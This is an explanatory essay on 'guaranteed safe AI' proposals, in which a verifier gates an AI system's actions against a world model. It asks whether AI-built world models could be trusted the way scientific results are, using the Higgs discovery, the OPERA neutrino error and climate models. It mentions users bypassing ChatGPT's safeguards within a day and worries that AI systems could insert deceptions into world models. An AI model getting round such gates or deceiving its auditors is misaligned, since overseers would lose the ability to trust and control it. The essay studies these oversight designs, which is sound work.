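# Scientific practice as a model for trusting theories no individual can verify

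## The safety proposal and its appeal to science

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for making powerful AI systems safe roughly as engineers make aircraft and nuclear plants safe, by working out, before anyone depends on the system, how likely it is to do harm. The name comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a position paper in which seventeen researchers drew together several converging lines of work.

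Every proposal in the family has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier shows, by proof or by a bound on probability, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The main difficulty is that whatever the verifier establishes holds only according to the world model, so somebody has to decide whether that model is right. For an AI system working in medicine or running a power grid, the model might be far larger than any one person could read, and AI systems would probably write much of it. One answer is that people already rely on theories they cannot verify themselves. Hardly anyone who takes a vaccine has checked the immunology behind it, but taking it is still reasonable because other people have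 repeated the studies, tested the predictions and looked for mistakes. On this view, if that is good enough for science, it may be good enough for an AI system's world model.

### A car with a gate in front of the wheels

AI companies mostly judge safety by testing. They question a finished model, ask skilled people to provoke it into misbehaving, and fix the problems they find. Dalrymple and colleagues think that testing alone cannot give a strong enough guarantee, because the tests cover only a tiny share of the situations a system will meet. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its precautions within a day of its release. They would like AI safety to improve the way bridge safety did. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s fell down within the decade, and a better theory of structures has since brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

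A self-driving car, one of the position paper's own examples, shows how the three components fit together. The podcast host Nathan Labenz worked through a version of it with two of the co-authors, Ben Goldhaber and Nora Ammann, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI?*. A large neural network drives the car. It takes in eight camera views, a map position and a destination, and outputs commands to steer, brake or accelerate. It seems to work, but nobody can say much about how. The proposal leaves the network unchanged and adds a gate that checks its commands before they reach the wheels.

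The world model behind the gate covers the rest of the car, the road, the weather and the other people on the road. Experts write some of it, and machine learning fills in other parts from driving data. The specification is a rulebook that ranks its rules, so that the car may break a minor rule to keep a major one. In Goldhaber's example, a car should almost never cross a double yellow line, but should do so to avoid hitting a person. When the network proposes a manoeuvre, the verifier uses the world model to work out what could follow and calculates an upper limit on the chance that the car breaks the rules. If that limit is below an agreed threshold, the command goes through. If not, the car slows down or pulls over. Ammann would have the public decide both the rules and the threshold.

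The resulting guarantee might be that, in a particular model of the road, the chance of a collision in the next ten seconds is at most one in a million. If the model leaves out cyclists riding against the traffic, the proof is still valid, but it gives no assurance about their safety.

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, argues forcefully that proving something about a simplified picture of the world does not prove it about the world itself. Advocates accept the premise. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) answers that a world model need not be exact as long as its claims are true, and that a monitor can switch to a backup system when events stop matching the model. This makes the requirements on the model much easier to meet, but someone must still judge whether its claims, however cautious, are true. There would be many claims to judge, because the position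 paper's definition says the model should cover every potential future effect that matters to the specification.

The verifier avoids this problem because one careful person can read the code it depends on. A formal proof about an AI system might be millions of lines long, but nobody has to read it. A small program called a proof kernel checks each step, and confidence in the proof rests on that program. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a kernel. The specification is harder, since words like "harm" are difficult to define formally, but it states what people want, and they can argue about that directly. The world model has no equivalent of the kernel, since no small program can check whether a description of the human liver is true.

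The position paper's other examples include an AI system that diagnoses disease, which needs a world model covering the human body and the environmental factors that make it ill. A system that screens orders for synthetic DNA needs a model of how molecular structure relates to disease, and one that proposes ways to stabilise the climate needs a model of the climate under each possible intervention. Each of these models is a large part of a science rather than a component in the ordinary engineering sense.

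### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of getting a world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | What a sceptic could check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world sit unstated in the training data and the design | Only how the AI system behaves |
| 1 | A black-box simulator that learned from data | Whether the simulator's outputs look right |
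| 2 | A machine-learned model that generates many probabilistic causal models | Whether it gives enough credence to models that humans have made |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, possibly written with AI help | All of it: human experts in the field audit the whole |
| 4 | Models of real phenomena, with proofs that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physics | The proofs, and the physics |
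| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | The proof alone |

One system can mix levels. For example, it might have a very rigorous model of its own sensors and a much weaker one of the people around it. Levels 4 and 5 are achievable where engineers control the surroundings and can write the model by hand, as they have for some aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that engineers could hand-write models of human users, the world economy or a fragile ecosystem. Those models would have to come from machine learning, perhaps from large language models that write them as computer programs, and would reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4 depending on how thoroughly people audit them. So the ambitious uses mostly depend on levels 2 and 3, the two levels that rely on human science to judge the model.

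At level 2, the AI system's machine-learned model spreads its credence over many probabilistic causal models rather than only one. A probabilistic causal model is a set of statements about what causes what, with probabilities attached. A simple example is the textbook account of an epidemic, in which infected people pass on a disease at some rate and then recover. People then take a causal model from the scientific literature and look up how much credence it received.

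A little arithmetic shows why the amount matters. Write *T* for a theory, *D* for the data and *a* for an action that the AI system proposes. The overall estimate of harm is an average over theories, each weighted by its credence:

P(harm | *a*, *D*) = Σ P(*T* | *D*) × P(harm | *a*, *T*)

No term in the sum is negative, so the total is at least as large as any single term. Take the term for the correct theory, *T\**, and rearrange:

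P(harm | *a*, *T\**) ≤ P(harm | *a*, *D*) ÷ P(*T\** | *D*)

Suppose the verifier shows that the average chance of harm is at most one in a million. If the correct theory holds 1% of the credence, the real chance of harm is at most one in ten thousand, which may be tolerable. If the correct theory holds only a billionth of the credence, the bound is a thousand, which rules out nothing because no probability exceeds one. The AI system therefore has to give the correct theory enough credence, but it doesn't have to know which theory is correct.

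That is a sensible thing to test for, and the test is easy to run, but it is rather weak. It relies on theories people already have, so it can't be used on questions where nobody has published a decent model, including some where people most want an AI system's help. A system that defers to the literature passes even if the literature is wrong. And a system that learned from the papers used in the test may give their models plenty of credence without having found out anything about the world.

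Level 3 goes further and requires experts to read every part of the model. A virologist can audit the virology and an electrical engineer can audit the grid, but for a model that spans many fields, "fully audited" can only mean that each part has had a competent reader. Nobody can vouch for the whole from their own reading, and no auditor specialises in mistakes in how the parts fit together. A level 3 model of any size is therefore already like a large scientific theory, because each auditor takes the other auditors' word for most of it.

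### Who would do the checking

Advocates have given several accounts of how people would validate a world model, and the demand seems to have softened over the years.

The earliest version of the proposal was also the strictest. Before the position paper, David "davidad" Dalrymple had a plan called the Open Agency Architecture, under which AI systems close to human level would help write a formal model of much of human scientific knowledge. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, Kolly and Segerie describe the model's scale as something like a cross between Google Earth and a couple of video games, and say it would draw on a review of two million scientific papers. Humans would verify it line by line. To make this manageable, Dalrymple wanted a version-control system similar to Git, which programmers use to track and approve changes to shared code, and to Wikipedia's review process. It would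 record every edit, who approved or disapproved, and their comments. The model would grow by small patches, each simple enough for a single expert in the relevant field to understand completely.

This is a clever division of labour, and it resembles the way science grows, one paper at a time. It also has the weakness of a level 3 audit, since patches that are each fully understood may add up to something that nobody understands. Kolly and Segerie raise a more practical worry. Dalrymple intended to write the model in terms of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning with whole sets of probability distributions where no single one is justified. They cite an estimate by its co-inventor, Vanessa Kosoy, that three people in the world fully understood the founding texts. An expert in liver disease would have to audit a model of the liver written in a language that almost nobody reads fluently.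 Dalrymple thought the whole project would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, but one reader who commented on the account found that very implausible.

By 2024 Dalrymple was directing a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to fund speculative research. In the programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) insists that teams of humans must audit the mathematical models, because the models are the "root of trust" for everything the verifier certifies. Experts in each field would supervise AI "copilots" that help to write the models.

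Replying to critics the following year, Ammann argues that people should not fully automate world modelling, because automation would let in the AI systems' mistakes and possibly their deceptions. Narrow AI systems should instead assist human experts, and the finished models should "ideally" stay open to a full human audit. She says the approach suits electrical grids, supply chains and other domains that are already well understood scientifically and not dominated by chaotic dynamics, but does not suit chatbots.

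Yoshua Bengio, another co-author of the position paper, gives the AI a much larger part by having it generate the theories. The non-profit organisation LawZero is now developing his design, which he calls Scientist AI. Bengio wants a system that models what is true and is honest about its uncertainty, rather than one that pursues goals or tries to please. Dalrymple and colleagues, citing Bengio's work, describe a method based on Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of each theory given the data. There are far too many theories for anyone to calculate this exactly, so researchers train a neural network to produce theories roughly in proportion to their probability. With more computing power, the network's output should come closer to the exact answer. To keep the theories readable, the training can favour those that survive translation into ordinary language and back.

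By itself this gives a level 2 model, and trust in it rests partly on the mathematics of the method. According to the mathematics, the network will approach the answer given by Bayes' rule, but that answer is limited to theories the network can express. If none of them is close to the truth, more computing power will not help, so someone outside the process still has to compare the theories with the world.

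### What became of the British programme

The £59 million ARIA programme is the largest attempt to build any of this, and it has changed a good deal. The original plan had three parts. The first would produce tools for writing models and checking proofs, the second would adapt advanced AI to build models and train verifiable systems, and the third would use a safeguarded system in a real operation, such as balancing an electricity grid. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) offered a single grant of £18 million for the second part, with a deadline of 1 October 2025.

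Nobody received the money. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from late November, Dalrymple recalls telling colleagues that the competition would more likely than not end without a winner, since the AI capabilities it was meant to develop now looked likely to arrive anyway. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they did not just stop, so they ended the competition and put the money into the tools. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA then dropped a planned round of funding for applications in physical infrastructure and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

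In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the second version of the thesis, Ammann gives two reasons for the changes. AI had advanced faster than the programme expected, and an international agreement to run powerful AI only behind verified gates had become less likely to come in time. Dalrymple goes further in *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, and regards the hope of worldwide coordination as gone, though the engineering idea stands. The programme runs to the end of 2027. By September 2026 it was accepting rolling applications for work on security-critical software, according to ARIA's *Funded projects* page.

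The turn to cybersecurity mostly postpones the question of trusting world models. Software is about the easiest case, because it is itself a written text and the world model needs only some assumptions about the hardware and about what an attacker can do. Ammann lists scientific modelling (epidemics, the climate, ecosystems, the economy) as a further frontier, and adds that verification in those fields may have to aim at consistency rather than correctness. That is a large concession, because many wrong models of an epidemic are consistent with themselves and with their stated assumptions.

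The role of the human auditors has also changed. In 2024, the plan was for teams of humans to audit the models. In the 2026 thesis, AI agents produce the formal work in bulk, and people concentrate on the specifications and assumptions, with tools that point out counterexamples and hidden assumptions. If all goes well, a small team will be able to audit and trust the output of a much larger fleet of AI agents. This may well be the only arrangement that can keep up with the volume of AI work, but it depends more on whatever reasons there are for trusting work that nobody on the team has read.

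### The appeal to science, in pieces

Nobody on the advocates' side seems to have written out the argument from science in full. Several of them have stated parts of it.

Dalrymple and colleagues cite the simulators that scientists already use for epidemics and particle physics as precedents for a hand-built world model. In defending level 4, they make the stronger claim that there is good reason to think the best current physics is completely accurate within certain domains. Physicists have yet to reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics, for instance, but that doesn't affect what an AI system does in a warehouse. They answer the objection that any world model might be wrong by saying that every plan for safe AI rests on beliefs about the world that might be wrong, and that building a world model at least lets people see those beliefs.

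Ammann said on The Cognitive Revolution that if humans can audit a world model, they can check whether it is compatible with "our best scientific understanding so far" and whether it accounts for what science is unsure of. Once the assumptions are explicit, critics can object that the model leaves something out. A black box also has assumptions, but critics can't examine them. Combined with Dalrymple's Git-and-Wikipedia review system, this suggests treating the world model as a scientific theory and having a community scrutinize it as scientists scrutinize theories.

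Two replies to Ammann's post show that some of the people involved were uncomfortable with this. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop that drafted the position paper and was offered co-authorship, commented that only a demonstration would do, not papers and posts, and added "Nullius in verba!" This motto of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, means roughly "take nobody's word for it".

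Steve Omohundro, an enthusiastic co-author, used the same discussion to attack a 1979 paper by Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis. They had argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, discussing and using its proof, and that formal proofs about computer programs would never get that treatment. Omohundro holds that the paper set computer science back by decades. He has a good case when it comes to the verifier, because a proof kernel can check proofs without any human readers. But there is no such kernel for checking the world model, and a social process is nearly all anyone can offer instead.

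### Hardwig on taking other people's word

The Royal Society's motto is a poor description of how scientists work, and the philosopher John Hardwig explained why in two papers. "Epistemic Dependence" (1985) starts from the observation that people believe many things for which they have no evidence of their own. Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer, for example, could not describe one study that shows it. Philosophers usually held that a belief is rational only if the believer has evidence for it, which would make most of what people believe irrational.

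Hardwig's solution is the principle that if Alice has good reasons to believe that Bob has good reasons to believe something, then Alice has good reasons to believe it too, even if she could not follow Bob's reasons. This is epistemic dependence, which means holding a belief based on other people's evidence that one has not checked or could not check. Hardwig thinks this is often rational, and that laypeople who insisted on judging for themselves would end up with worse beliefs because their inquiry would be much poorer than an expert's.

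Experts, like laypeople, may rely on evidence they have not seen. Hardwig's most striking example is a physics paper from the early 1980s on particles containing the charm quark. It had 99 authors, many of whom could not have done one another's work, and none of whom individually had the evidence for the result. Hardwig saw two ways to describe this. Either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the group knows the result but none of its members do.

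In "The Role of Trust in Knowledge" (1991), Hardwig argued that such dependence rests on the character of the people one depends on. They have to be competent, conscientious and truthful, and they have to know the limits of their competence. Hardwig rejected the suggestion that peer review, repeat experiments and the fear of exposure make character unnecessary, because each of these safeguards needs honest people to run it. This argument should worry anyone who wants to extend such dependence to AI. Philosophers have since argued over whether "trust" is the right word for machines, since one places trust in an agent who can be held responsible, or whether people merely rely on machines as they do on anything else they expect to work.

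The argument from science, by contrast, depends on the premise that trust in scientific theories rests mostly on procedures, because procedures are the part of science that might transfer to an AI-built world model. Three procedures matter most.

Replication means repeating a study, with new data or another team, to see whether the result holds. It catches flukes and errors peculiar to one laboratory, instrument or researcher. Rerunning the same analysis on the same data is a weaker check because it finds mistakes in the calculation but not in the data.

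Prediction means using a theory to say what observers will find, and then looking. It matters that the prediction comes first, because almost any theory with enough adjustable parts can match results that are already in. The strict form is blind prediction, in which people commit to a prediction before they know the answer. This guards against fitting the theory to the facts, even unknowingly.

Institutional criticism is how a field gets qualified people to look for faults in each other's work. It includes peer review, rival teams, review within a collaboration, published rebuttals, and retractions. The sociologist Robert Merton called the underlying norm "organized skepticism" in 1942. Criticism can find problems that the other two checks miss, such as a bad inference or an assumption that every team shares, but it depends heavily on critics having the competence and a motive to object.

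All three checks leave evidence that an outsider can understand. Someone who cannot follow an analysis can still find out whether a second team got the same result, whether the prediction came true, and whether able opponents tried to refute the claim and failed. In Hardwig's terms, the checks give Alice her reasons for thinking that Bob has good reasons.

### The argument in four premises

What follows is a reconstruction from these pieces, and the advocates might not sign every line of it.

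1. No individual can verify more than a small part of science.
2. People are nevertheless right to trust a great deal of it.
3. They are right to because replication, prediction and institutional criticism have tested it.
4. People can apply the same three checks to a world model that AI has built.

Therefore people can be right to trust an AI-built world model that has passed the checks, even if no individual can verify it.

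The first premise is hard to deny, but its scope matters. The discovery of the Higgs boson is the extreme case, involving thousands of physicists compared with 99 in Hardwig's example. Mathematics is a harder test of the premise, because a proof was supposed to be the one thing a single reader could check from beginning to end, but some proofs are now too long for that.

The second premise needs its qualification, "a great deal". For decades, psychologists published findings in reviewed journals, and the public and other psychologists believed them, but many did not hold up when other teams repeated the studies. Anyone who trusted that literature because it was science was making a mistake. So the argument needs a way people could have used at the time to tell the good cases from the bad ones.

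That is the role of the third premise, where the most can go wrong. Different fields rely on very different mixtures of the checks. Climate scientists cannot rerun the Earth's climate, and many of their predictions are about future decades. Mathematicians have no experiments to repeat and rely almost entirely on criticism. Nearly all the physicists who could check the Higgs result belonged to the collaborations that produced it. If each of these fields still deserves trust, then either the checks can substitute for one another or the trust depends on something else, perhaps the honesty that Hardwig insisted on.

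Two cases bear on the fourth premise, which concerns AI directly. The first is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It is epistemically opaque, meaning that nobody can follow its steps well enough to see why it gives the result it does. Biologists accepted it because it succeeded at blind prediction. That is encouraging for advocates, but those predictions were checked against the shapes of real proteins, which human experimenters had measured. The second case is AI-written papers reviewed by AI, where the premise looks weakest. The first three premises describe people checking the work of other people, who had different training, different blind spots and reputations to lose. The success of human science cannot show whether a check counts for as much when AI systems do both the work and the checking.

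Even if all four premises hold, they show only that trusting the model would be reasonable in the way that trusting a good theory is. A verifier needs a stronger conclusion, because it takes the model as given and assigns a number to the result.

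## How thousands of physicists established the Higgs boson

The Higgs boson is an elementary particle that theorists predicted in 1964. Its discovery in 2012 is probably the best case for trusting a result that no individual can verify. It took place at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva where CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, collides protons. Two collaborations, ATLAS and CMS, each have more than 3,000 physicists and run their own detector on the ring. They announced the new particle on the same day in July 2012. They later pooled their data in *Combined Measurement of the Higgs Boson Mass* (2015), which has 5,154 authors. The names and affiliations take up 24 of the paper's 33 pages, according to Scientific American's *Our Trust in Science Is Complicated*.

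No single physicist could have checked all of the work, since learning the detector's magnets alone well enough to vouch for them probably takes a career. The ATLAS detector weighs about 7,000 tons and has around 100 million readout channels (Junk and Lyons, 2020, *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results*). Protons collide at its centre about a billion times a second, but the electronics can record at most 1,000 of those collisions. An automatic filter selects which ones to keep, and the rest are permanently lost. Other software turns the signals into particle tracks, which physicists then compare statistically with what theory predicts.

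### A prediction with one number missing

A Higgs boson decays almost at once, so physicists look for the particles it decays into, which are sometimes a pair of photons. They use the photons' energies and directions to calculate the mass of whatever produced them. They do this for a great many pairs and plot the results. Ordinary processes give a smooth curve, and a new particle adds a small bump at its mass.

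The theory did not predict the particle's mass, so the physicists did not know where to expect the bump. Earlier experiments had ruled out every mass below 600 GeV except some between 116 and 127 GeV. (A GeV is a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass, and a proton is about 1 GeV.) But for any mass, theorists could calculate how often collisions should produce the particle and how often it should decay in each possible way, so experimenters could test these rates as well as look for a bump. The CMS Collaboration (2012), in *Observation of a new boson at a mass of 125 GeV*, measured a rate 0.87 times the prediction, give or take 0.23. The ATLAS Collaboration (2012), in *Observation of a New Particle*, got 1.4, give or take 0.3. Both are reasonably close to 1, and nobody in 1964 could have adjusted the theory to fit these results.

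### Deciding before looking

Both collaborations had already seen hints near 125 GeV in their 2011 data. The hints were encouraging but also risky, because people who know where they want a bump can often get one by changing which collisions they count. For the 2012 data, CMS formally fixed its selection rules before anyone examined the region where the signal might be. ATLAS froze two of its analyses before looking at the new data. In a third, it kept the signal region hidden until its predictions matched the data in samples made up mostly of ordinary processes.

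Junk and Lyons describe what can happen without this precaution. In 1981 experimenters at Stanford reported fractional electric charges on small niobium balls in 14 of 39 measurements, which suggested that quarks could exist on their own. They had been deciding which runs to accept and which corrections to apply while they could see the answer. The physicist Luis Alvarez suggested having the computer add a secret random number to each result until they had made those decisions, and they never published another result from the experiment.

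Blinding in a large collaboration still depends on the honesty that Hardwig insisted on, because members could look if they wanted to.

### Review by colleagues and rivals

CMS ran two further analyses of its own photon data, one with simpler selection rules and one that modelled the background differently, and the bump appeared in both. An analysis must also pass review by many colleagues. Junk and Lyons describe the procedure at CDF, an earlier collider experiment near Chicago, as typical. A working group questions the analysts, asks for more studies, and questions them again. A committee of members who did not work on the result reviews the draft paper, and then the whole collaboration may comment, usually in two rounds. Members who still disagree can take their names off the paper. It then goes to a journal, whose referees often belong to rival collaborations.

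A collaboration's internal review can take months or even years. Members accept this partly because a false discovery would embarrass thousands of authors who had no hand in the analysis. The arrangement encourages scepticism, but Junk and Lyons admit that members can repeat an argument to one another until nobody questions it, and that outside referees sometimes catch mistakes that thousands of authors missed.

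### What five sigma means

Particle physicists claim a discovery only at five sigma, a measure of how surprising the data would be if there were no new particle. In one search, CMS looked for Higgs bosons decaying into four electrons or muons (heavier relatives of the electron). Near 125 GeV, CMS expected 3.8 such events from ordinary processes and found nine. If the true average is 3.8, chance alone will produce nine or more about once in 60 experiments, so the result was interesting but not enough to claim a discovery. CMS then took account of the details of each event and added the photon pairs and three other kinds of decay, which brought the combined result to 5.0 sigma.

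At five sigma, ordinary processes would produce an excess at least that large about once in 3.5 million tries, but this is not the probability that the Higgs boson doesn't exist. Junk and Lyons illustrate the difference with an example: perhaps half of all murderers eat toast for breakfast, but very few people who eat toast are murderers. Estimating the probability that the particle doesn't exist also requires a judgment about how likely it was to exist before seeing the data. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) notes that most particle physicists would have bet on the Higgs boson well before they had direct evidence.

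The five-sigma calculation assumes that the experimenters understand their equipment and the ordinary processes, so it doesn't measure whether they made a mistake. If they misunderstand either, they can get five sigma or more for a particle that doesn't exist.

*The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) traces the five-sigma rule to searches in the 1960s, when physicists were examining so many charts that large flukes were bound to turn up. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) quotes an estimate of several four-sigma flukes and hundreds of three-sigma ones every year. Physicists now partly correct for this by reporting two figures. The local significance reflects the chance of a fluke at one particular mass, and the global significance, which is lower, reflects the chance of one anywhere in the range they searched. The CMS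 result alone fell slightly short of five sigma in global significance.

### What the two experiments shared

That is partly why having two experiments mattered. Each recorded its own collisions, so a fluke in one did not make a fluke in the other more likely. The detectors are also quite different. CMS measures photons with about 76,000 crystals of lead tungstate, and ATLAS measures them with liquid argon, so a flaw in one design would be unlikely to produce a bump at the same mass in the other.

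But the experiments were only partly independent. Both studied collisions from the same accelerator and relied on the same underlying theory. Both simulated collisions with some of the same programs, including POWHEG and PYTHIA, and used Geant to simulate how particles pass through a detector. The two teams had also developed their statistical method together. A mistake in any of these could have caused correlated errors in the two results, which would have made their agreement weaker evidence than it looked.

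The two collaborations' shared theory and simulations were probably a small problem for the claim that a new particle exists. In the photon search, both estimated the background by fitting a smooth curve to the real data, and they calibrated their detectors with the Z boson, a particle known since 1983. A mistake in the shared theory or simulations would mostly have affected the predicted rate, so the claim that the particle behaves as the theory predicts depended more on that shared work.

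### Neutrinos that arrived early

In September 2011 another collaboration reported a result of about six sigma that turned out to be wrong. CERN was sending a beam of neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, to the OPERA detector 730 kilometres away under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. The neutrinos seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. SpaceRef's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* gives their apparent speed as 20 parts per million above that of light, which would have contradicted special relativity. The result was based on more than 15,000 neutrinos, so chance was not a plausible explanation.

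The main cause was a badly connected optical cable, as Adam, Agafonova and colleagues explain in the revised version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2011). An 8.3-kilometre fibre carried the time signal from a GPS receiver on the surface to a clock underground. OPERA had measured the delay along the fibre in 2006 and 2007 by two different methods, which agreed. But from about August 2008, too little light got through the connection, which set the clock back by about 73 nanoseconds.

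All the data in the analysis came after that. The team compared day with night and summer with spring and autumn, and found no problem. In late 2011 it repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses of neutrinos. The neutrinos still arrived early, because the repeat depended on the same cable.

OPERA's own members found the fault when they remeasured the delay that December, and traced it to the connection by mid-February. They also found that an oscillator in the clock ran slightly fast, which had masked part of the error. Another detector in the laboratory, LVD, helped date the fault. A few cosmic-ray muons travel almost horizontally through the mountain and cross both detectors, which are 160 metres apart. The difference between the times the two detectors recorded for these muons jumped in August 2008 and jumped back in December 2011, when the team reconnected the cable.

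In March 2012, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, 2012) reported that a third detector at Gran Sasso had measured neutrinos from the same beam travelling at the speed of light. On 8 June, CERN updated its original announcement with the same finding from four experiments, including OPERA. OPERA's corrected measurement showed the neutrinos arriving 6.5 nanoseconds early, a difference smaller than the measurement's uncertainties. Physicists had found the likely faults in five months and settled the matter in less than nine.

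### The bump at 750 GeV

In December 2015 both ATLAS and CMS reported more photon pairs than expected with a mass of around 750 GeV, six times the Higgs boson's mass. This time no established theory had predicted a particle. The table compares the first figures for this excess, from *Effective interpretations of a diphoton excess* (2015), with those for the Higgs boson.

| Excess | Local significance | Global significance | Chance of such a fluke anywhere in the range |
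|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs boson, ATLAS | 5.9 sigma | 5.1 sigma | 1 in 6 million |
| Higgs boson, CMS | 5.0 sigma | 4.6 sigma | 1 in 470,000 |
| 750 GeV, ATLAS | 3.6 sigma | 2.0 sigma | 1 in 44 |
| 750 GeV, CMS | 2.6 sigma | 1.2 sigma | 1 in 9 |

Some theorists were impressed that two detectors had a bump in the same place. *First interpretation of the 750 GeV di-photon resonance at the LHC* (2015) put the combined global significance above three sigma and called it strong evidence for new physics. This was not foolish, because once ATLAS had found a bump at 750 GeV, a CMS bump at the same mass needed a much smaller correction for the number of masses searched. For a while the case improved. The ATLAS Collaboration's fuller analysis of the same data, *Search for resonances in diphoton events* (2016), raised its local significance to 3.9 sigma, and CMS reached 3.4 sigma by adding older data.

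By August 2016, eight months after the first announcement, the collaborations had several times as much data and the bump had disappeared. *Physics at the LHC Run-2 and Beyond* (2016) attributes it to chance, and adds that even the global significances don't account for all the other searches in which a fluke might have appeared. Neither collaboration had claimed a discovery. They still correct for the chance of a fluke anywhere in the range a search covers. In *Search for a narrow resonance* (2026), CMS reported an excess at 13.6 GeV with a local significance of 3.5 sigma but a global significance of only 1.9 sigma.

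### Why the mistakes came out

More data was enough to get rid of the 750 GeV bump, but OPERA could have kept collecting neutrinos for another ten years and only become more certain of the wrong answer. To find the error, somebody had to test the cable or use a different clock.

Agreement between teams has also misled particle physicists. In 2003, four experiments reported evidence for a particle made of five quarks, at four to five sigma, and six more did so over the next couple of years. Some of the physicists won national prizes. Larger studies, including a repeat of one of the original experiments with much more data, then failed to find the particle, and physicists concluded that it does not exist. Junk and Lyons think the likely causes include poor estimates of the background and analysts choosing which events to include while they could see the results. Because the ten teams could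 all make the same mistakes, their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement between two teams that had fixed their methods in advance.

The physicists' motives also matter. ATLAS and CMS compete for the same discoveries, and each would be glad to find a mistake in the other's work. Junk and Lyons report that rival collaborations won't share a committee of statisticians because they fear competitors would recommend too much caution. Experimenters also rarely test their own theories, and they would make their names by overturning the accepted theory of particles rather than by confirming it again. But after decades of work, both collaborations wanted the collider to find something. Rivalry does little to counter a shared hope, so it was important that they had committed to a method and a threshold beforehand.

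The discovery of the Higgs boson is good evidence that people can be right to trust a result that none of them could check alone. Having thousands of physicists check the result helped because they knew about different parts of the experiment and had their own reasons to look for faults. Their numbers would have helped much less if they had all depended on one detector, as OPERA's repeated measurements depended on one cable. They could also run the collider again whenever they needed new data, an option most sciences don't have.

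## Why climate models are trusted, and how far

Climate scientists can't rerun the twentieth century without burning coal, so they experiment on computer models of the climate. These are the closest existing thing to the world models that guaranteed safe AI would need. A single model can contain several million lines of code, as Jebeile and Crucifix point out in *Multi model ensembles in climate science* (2020). Teams have been extending some of these models for decades, and governments consult the results before deciding how fast to cut emissions or how high to build a sea wall.

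Nobody understands the whole of a climate model. O’Loughlin (2023) notes in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons* that no scientist on a development team fully knows how the team designed, adjusted and tested its own model, let alone another team's.

### Physics, and numbers that make it fit

A climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into a grid of boxes and calculates, in short time steps, how air, water and heat move between them. The equations for this are standard physics, and hardly anyone disputes them.

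Boxes are often about 100 kilometres wide, and a model can't directly simulate anything smaller, such as a single cloud. Modellers instead write a parameterisation, a simplified formula that estimates the combined effect of all the clouds in a box from its average conditions. Some come from theory and some from measurements. Many contain numbers that nobody can measure directly, such as how large the ice crystals in a cloud must grow before the model treats them as snow.

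Modellers settle these numbers by tuning, or adjusting them until the model fits observations. In a simulation of a stable climate, the energy leaving the top of the atmosphere must match the energy coming in, or the simulated planet drifts hotter or colder. When researchers ran CESM2, a model from the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado, on a coarser grid, they had to cut the size at which the model turns ice into snow from 0.5 to 0.2 millimetres to restore the balance. The new number made up for other effects of the coarser grid and did not reflect any change in real snow.

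Tuning weakens the most obvious test of a climate model, whether it reproduces the climate of the past. A model may match the past because its physics is right or because somebody adjusted it to match. Even modellers who never tune to the temperature record know what it looks like, and O'Loughlin cites the philosopher Wendy Parker's point that this knowledge may influence how they choose between reasonable options. Particle physicists hide results from themselves to prevent this kind of influence, but climate scientists already know the twentieth-century record.

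The test still shows that models do some things better than others. MetLink (2020) reproduces charts from an Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) report that show how well simulated patterns correlate with observed ones. The scale for temperature runs only from 0.95 to 1, while the scale for rainfall starts at 0.5 to fit lower correlations.

### Forecasts that came due

Forecasts test a climate model better than past temperatures do, but the results take decades to come in. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 forecasts of global average temperature, published between 1970 and 2001, with the temperatures that followed, up to 2017 or the end of the forecast. It counted a forecast as consistent with the observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them included zero. Ten of the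 17 were consistent, four had too much warming and three had too little.

A forecast can also fail for reasons unrelated to the physics, because modellers have to guess how much carbon dioxide and other pollution people will emit. In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen and colleagues published a forecast that became famous through testimony to the US Congress. The scenario they thought most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54%, largely because they expected more methane and halocarbons (industrial gases once common in refrigerators) to enter the atmosphere than did.

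Hausfather and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison, of how much warming each model produced for a given forcing. Forcing is the change that greenhouse gases and other influences make to the planet's energy balance, in watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.7, so they scaled every result to that:

warming at doubled CO₂ = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

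On this measure, 14 of the 17 forecasts passed, including Hansen's middle scenario. Correcting forecasts after the event could make them fail as well as pass. One from 1970 had matched the temperatures but failed once the forcing was taken into account.

The correction also showed that some of the models' accuracy was luck. Several models from the 1970s left out the ocean's slow uptake of heat, which made them warm too readily. They also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low, and the two errors roughly cancelled.

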